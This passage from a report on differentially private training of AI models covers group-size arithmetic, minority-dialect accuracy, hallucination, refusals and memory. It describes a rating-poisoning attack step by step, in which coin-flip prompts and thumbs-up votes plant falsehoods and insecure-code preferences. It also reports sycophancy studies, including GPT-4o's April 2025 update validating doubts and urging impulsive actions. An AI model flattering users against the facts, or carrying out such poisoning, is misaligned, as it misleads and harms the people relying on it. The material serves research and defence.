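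Real groups have to be much larger than the formula gives. It assumes that everyone in the group sends an update of the full permitted length, that these updates all point in the same direction, and that everyone else's updates cancel out along that direction. A real update reflects a person's job, friends and the week's news as well as their dialect, so the group's updates don't all point the same way. A signal of one standard deviation is also unreliable, because noise alone would push the model at least that far in the same direction in about one run out of six.

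Suppose instead that only a tenth of each update reflects what the group shares, and that the signal should be three times the noise. The group then has to be 30 times as large:

| Users in training | Minimum group | Group under the stricter assumptions | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 19 | 580 | 1.2% |
| 1 million | 87 | 2,600 | 0.26% |
| 10 million | 275 | 8,200 | 0.08% |

The factor of 30 is a guess, but whatever its value, a provider with more users can learn from groups that make up a smaller share of them. The first row is too optimistic, because 50,000 users would fill only about eight rounds, too few to train a model well. With 500 people per round, training would last 100 rounds and the minimum group size would rise from 19 to 70.

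Low participation makes this worse. In the earlier example, a dialect had 20,000 speakers among a million users, but opt-in consent left 1,000 speakers among 295,000 participants. Under the stricter assumptions, a group needs about 1,400 members in a population of that size, so the model might miss the dialect.

A developer can lower the minimum group size by training on the data more than once. Four passes make the signal four times as large and the noise only twice as large, which halves the minimum group size but doubles epsilon to about 2. Using noise that cancels between rounds, as Gboard does, also lowers the minimum.

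### Unequal losses

In *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported that private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Clipping and noise may limit what the model learns from a minority's data.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, prove that a private model with high overall accuracy must sometimes be much less accurate on small groups. They consider data with a few large groups and very many tiny ones, some with only one record. Because differential privacy hides the influence of any single record, the model can hardly learn the right answer for a group that has only one. For any epsilon below 1.11 and delta below 0.01, there are datasets on which a private method errs at most 2.5% of the time overall, but its error rate on the small groups is at least 50 percentage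 points higher. The result applies to methods that make no mistakes on groups with two or more records. Under very strict privacy, a method can treat everyone equally only by being inaccurate for everyone.

The proof treats groups as unrelated, so the model can't apply what it learns about one to another. But a dialect shares most of its words and grammar with the standard language, so a model can learn those from all users. It is more likely to miss the features that only the dialect's speakers use.

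*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) tested private image generators and found that small groups sometimes lose more quality than others. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared a single shared generator with a separate generator for each group. Without privacy, separate generators treated the groups more equally. Under strong privacy, they produced worse data for the minority, because the same amount of noise has a larger effect on a smaller group. For one of the simpler generators, differential privacy made no visible difference. Giving each dialect its own model could therefore make results worse for less common dialects under strong privacy. The larger effect of noise on small groups also explains why small languages get weaker privacy guarantees or worse keyboards.

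Evidence is missing on how well privately trained assistants serve dialect speakers. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that ordinary language models put these speakers at a disadvantage at every stage of development, and that fixing one stage doesn't close the gap with other speakers. Researchers studying private training would have to measure this gap before and after adding noise, or they could attribute an existing disadvantage to privacy protection.

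Results on stereotypes are mixed. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma with two Gemma models trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma favoured stereotypes less in tests of which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, but not consistently when writing text, answering questions or predicting outcomes such as income. VaultGemma's older design may explain some of the differences. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Srivastava and others in which private fine-tuning strengthened stereotypes because the examples that contradicted them had less influence.

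The same difficulty arises with minority preferences as with rare words. Suppose that everyone in a small group prefers the same answer and that randomized response protects their ratings at an epsilon of 1. Four unanimous ratings would differ from an even split by two standard deviations without the noise, but it takes about 19 to get the same separation with it.

### Factual errors

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether private training makes models state more falsehoods. The study fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters whose original training data ended in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that were first written after the cut-off. The privacy guarantee applied to individual passages of 512 tokens.

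The researchers then gave the models the titles of those articles and had them write the text. A second model split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The researchers also tested VaultGemma and compared it with other models:

| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
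| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| VaultGemma 1B, epsilon 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-J's score by 4.8 points on the AI articles, while private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 16 raised it by only 0.9. On the science articles, the gains were 4.0 and 1.5 points. So the privately tuned models made more errors than the ordinary one mainly because they had learned less. The score fell below the untuned model's only at an epsilon of 8 on the AI articles, and that small drop may be due to chance.

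The gap was larger when people checked the claims. Five computer science students rated claims from 30 AI articles. Among the articles on which both models had done fairly well, the real article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at an epsilon of 16.

Private training from scratch reduced performance more. VaultGemma scored about 9 to 11 points below Gemma 3, and on the science articles it did no better than GPT-2, a 2019 model that had not been trained on them. VaultGemma's older recipe may again explain part of the gap to Gemma 3. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma and scored far higher, but it has twice as many parameters.

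Ramesh and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Private models spread their probability over more possible next words, so a wrong name or number has a better chance of appearing. A model that assigns similar probabilities to two doses of a drug still writes only one of them, and the reader can't see that the other was about as likely.

Another experiment measured how often a fact has to appear in the training data for a model to learn it. The researchers invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. A larger dataset with bigger batches would reduce the effect of the noise and lower these thresholds, so they don't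 apply directly to a commercial assistant. The logic is the same as in the group-size estimate, with repeated records in place of people.

The protection is meant to keep the model from learning Marta's diagnosis, but it also keeps the model from learning useful facts, such as a rare drug interaction that three doctors mention in a hospital's records. Developers may be able to avoid much of this loss, because private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew. They could teach the model medical facts from public text, without adding noise, and use patients' messages only to teach it how people ask and what kind of answer helps them.

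### Helpfulness, refusals and confidence

Noise also weakens what a model learns about being helpful. Wu and colleagues trained models on human judgments of helpfulness, using a method that applies randomized response to the ratings. Their private models had win rates of 53.0% at an epsilon of 0.1, 55.4% at 0.5 and 60.7% at 2, compared with 70.4% for ordinary DPO. Some of that gap may come from the method being designed to be cautious about uncertain answers, rather than from the noise.

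With DP-SGD, Jiang and colleagues got an average margin between preferred and rejected answers of only 0.01 on DPO's scale, compared with 0.39 without privacy protection. A model trained this way would behave almost as it did before preference training, including on safety.

None of these results measures safety separately. The dataset in the PrivDPO tests combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harm, and the researchers report one score for both. Another of their datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgments of honesty and truthfulness, but each pair of answers has only one overall label. A private model could score well by learning to be helpful while learning little about when to refuse.

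Yang, Liu and Li (2026) measured helpfulness and harmlessness separately in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, but did not use differential privacy. They supplemented ordinary DPO training with pairs of answers in which the preferred answer withheld an invented identifier and the rejected one revealed it. The baseline had 500 comparisons about helpfulness and 500 about harm. The largest mixture added 1,076 privacy pairs.

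| Model | Privacy examples | Helpful answer preferred | Harmless answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | None | 57.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 1,076 | 58.8% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | None | 61.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1,076 | 59.8% | 48.9% |

Harmlessness fell steadily in the small model as the researchers added privacy examples. In the larger model it dipped and then rose, with large differences between runs. Even the baseline models favoured the harmless answer less than half the time, so these experiments provide little evidence about an assistant with working safety training.

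The privacy benefit is also less clear than it looks. After the extra training, the models gave the invented identifiers a lower probability than the baseline, which had never seen them. This means the models had learned to avoid the identifiers rather than to memorize less. Yang and colleagues don't claim a formal privacy guarantee.

No published experiment seems to measure refusals separately under differential privacy. The group-size estimate suggests cause for concern, because dangerous requests make up a small share of conversations. Noise could obscure the few ratings that teach a model to handle an overdose question carefully, while the model still learns a general preference for polite answers. Developers can reduce this risk by training refusals on examples their own staff write, since those examples need no noise.

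Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, has received a little more attention. Ramesh and colleagues measured flatter probabilities for the next word, but this doesn't show whether an assistant would say "I'm not sure" at the right moments. They also didn't test training that encourages an assistant to do so.

### Poisoned ratings

Limiting each person's influence could also make an assistant safer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary user could plant a falsehood in a model using only prompts and ratings. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and write either a true sentence or a false one, depending on the result, then presses thumbs-up whenever the false sentence appears. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to other users who never mention a coin.

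The researchers used this to teach models about an invented animal called a wag, and to make them spread false financial news and favour insecure code. A few hundred ratings were enough in their experiments. To find the upper limit of the damage, they also put false answers directly into 10% of 2,000 training examples. The model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check would have missed the attack. A large provider has far more honest ratings than these experiments did, but Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

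Clipping by user would count an attacker's 200 ratings as one contribution. Leaving delta aside, a user-level epsilon of 1 would also prevent one account from making any particular outcome of training more than 2.7 times as likely. A per-rating guarantee would help much less. Hillel and colleagues didn't test clipping by user or a user-level guarantee.

The protection has a weakness that follows from the arithmetic behind the group-size estimate. An attacker with several hundred fake accounts looks like a small group of real people who agree with each other. Noise strong enough to hide the fake accounts also hides a real minority of similar size, so a developer still needs to check whether accounts are genuine and new claims are true.

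### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning a bias that many users share. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to agree with and please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

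The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks this change, combined with others such as fresher data and changes to memory, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

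Human ratings generally favour agreement with the user only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, measuring how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of it came from cases in which the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on who does the rating and what the developer asks them.

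Even a weak tendency shared across users is strong enough to survive the noise. If a million users each contributed one comparison, with the same 8.6-point difference as in Chatbot Arena, there would be 86,000 more updates towards agreement than away from it, while the noise would equal about 87 full-length updates. Even if only a hundredth of each update concerned agreement, the signal would be about ten times the noise. Private training on the ratings behind the GPT-4o update would probably have produced much the same flattery.

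Adding noise for privacy might even have made the flattery worse. A preference for pleasant answers can affect ratings on every topic, while a correction of a particular mistake appears in only a few ratings, so noise would remove more of the corrections than of the preference. Nobody appears to have tested this.

A developer can avoid using private ratings by having another model rate the answers, but that model's ratings have their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with rules that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests,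 compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. For 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing a value sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. Whether the ratings come from users or a model, the remedy is to test for flattery directly and reward correct answers, since a privacy guarantee doesn't change what the ratings reward.

### Personalization outside the shared model

If the shared model can't learn a user's habits, the assistant can store them separately. It might keep a list of facts about the user and add the relevant ones to each prompt. It could also train a small adapter that it loads only for that user, or adjust a model on the user's own phone. None of these methods needs added noise to protect privacy, as long as only that user receives the output. They can also retain details that no large group of users shares, such as the name of someone's sourdough starter.

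Withdrawal is also easier than with a shared model, because Marta can simply delete a stored fact or an adapter.

An assistant's memory creates another store of sensitive data. An entry such as "has multiple sclerosis, works early shifts at the supermarket" puts in one line what an intruder would otherwise have to piece together from many conversations. The provider also can't separate the entry from the user's account, because the assistant has to load the right user's memory. The store can also grow to include much more than chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's web search history and that Meta's assistant uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

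An adapter is harder to read than a list, but it could still memorize Marta's letter if the developer trains it on her chats without noise. At ten megabytes each, adapters for ten million users would also take up 100 terabytes. If the provider later combined them into a better shared model, it would need to apply differential privacy again.

Keeping the adapter or the memory on the phone protects it from a break-in at the provider. This works well for small tools such as SwiftKey's personal dictionary. For a large assistant, the phone could store the memory but would still have to send the relevant parts to a server with each request. Sealed hardware can protect those parts while the server generates the answer.

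People may also dislike a model that imitates them too closely. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and others fine-tuned models on individuals' social media posts, and many participants called the results creepy, invasive or uncanny.

### Memory and flattery

Personal details can make an assistant less willing to disagree. To test this with real conversations, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They counted how often a model failed to point out any wrongdoing, with and without information about a student.

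A memory profile, which summarizes a model's information about the user, increased such agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became 25% more agreeable when given the user's actual conversations. Some of the effect did not come from information about the user, because invented conversations also made Llama 15% and Gemini 9% more agreeable.

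Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify, and sent them to 14 models. Another model judged whether the answer agreed when it should have objected. They compared different kinds of information placed before the message:

| Information before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
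|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +7.0 points |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 points |
| The same profile, then a long series of maths, science and coding questions | +2.4 points |
| A long conversation with personal content, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Maths, science and coding questions only | −1.5 points |

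The matching profile made every model more agreeable, but by very different amounts, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Memory therefore doesn't inevitably lead to flattery. The profiles were neat paragraphs invented for the test, while real memories are often sparse or out of date, so the figures don't show how often memory leads to flattery in daily use.

The way an assistant stores its memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that read the earlier chats directly, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. The step that extracts facts from conversations contributed substantially to the increase. This creates a tradeoff with privacy, because a short list of facts is usually easier to protect than a full archive of chats.

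*OP-Bench* (2026) describes an assistant confirming something it never stored, an error that is possible only with a memory. If Marta wrote, "As I told you, my doctor says night shifts are fine," the assistant might agree without any record of that conversation.

Personalization can reduce some kinds of deference. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models. When people asked for open-ended personal advice, six of the nine gave more emotional support in personalized answers, but the personalized answers accepted the user's description of the problem less often. Knowing more about a user may help a model identify when the real problem is different.

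OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o episode reflect this ambiguity. The company saw memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. As part of the remedy, it offered more personalization features so that users could choose how ChatGPT behaves. These features help people who want blunt answers, but they also let others choose an assistant that never contradicts them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the user's profile when a question calls for a factual correction. For Marta, the assistant could always load her preference for short notes, load her illness only when she writes about her shifts, and leave out her opinions when she asks whether a claim about a new treatment is true. This would also send less of her private information to the server with each request.
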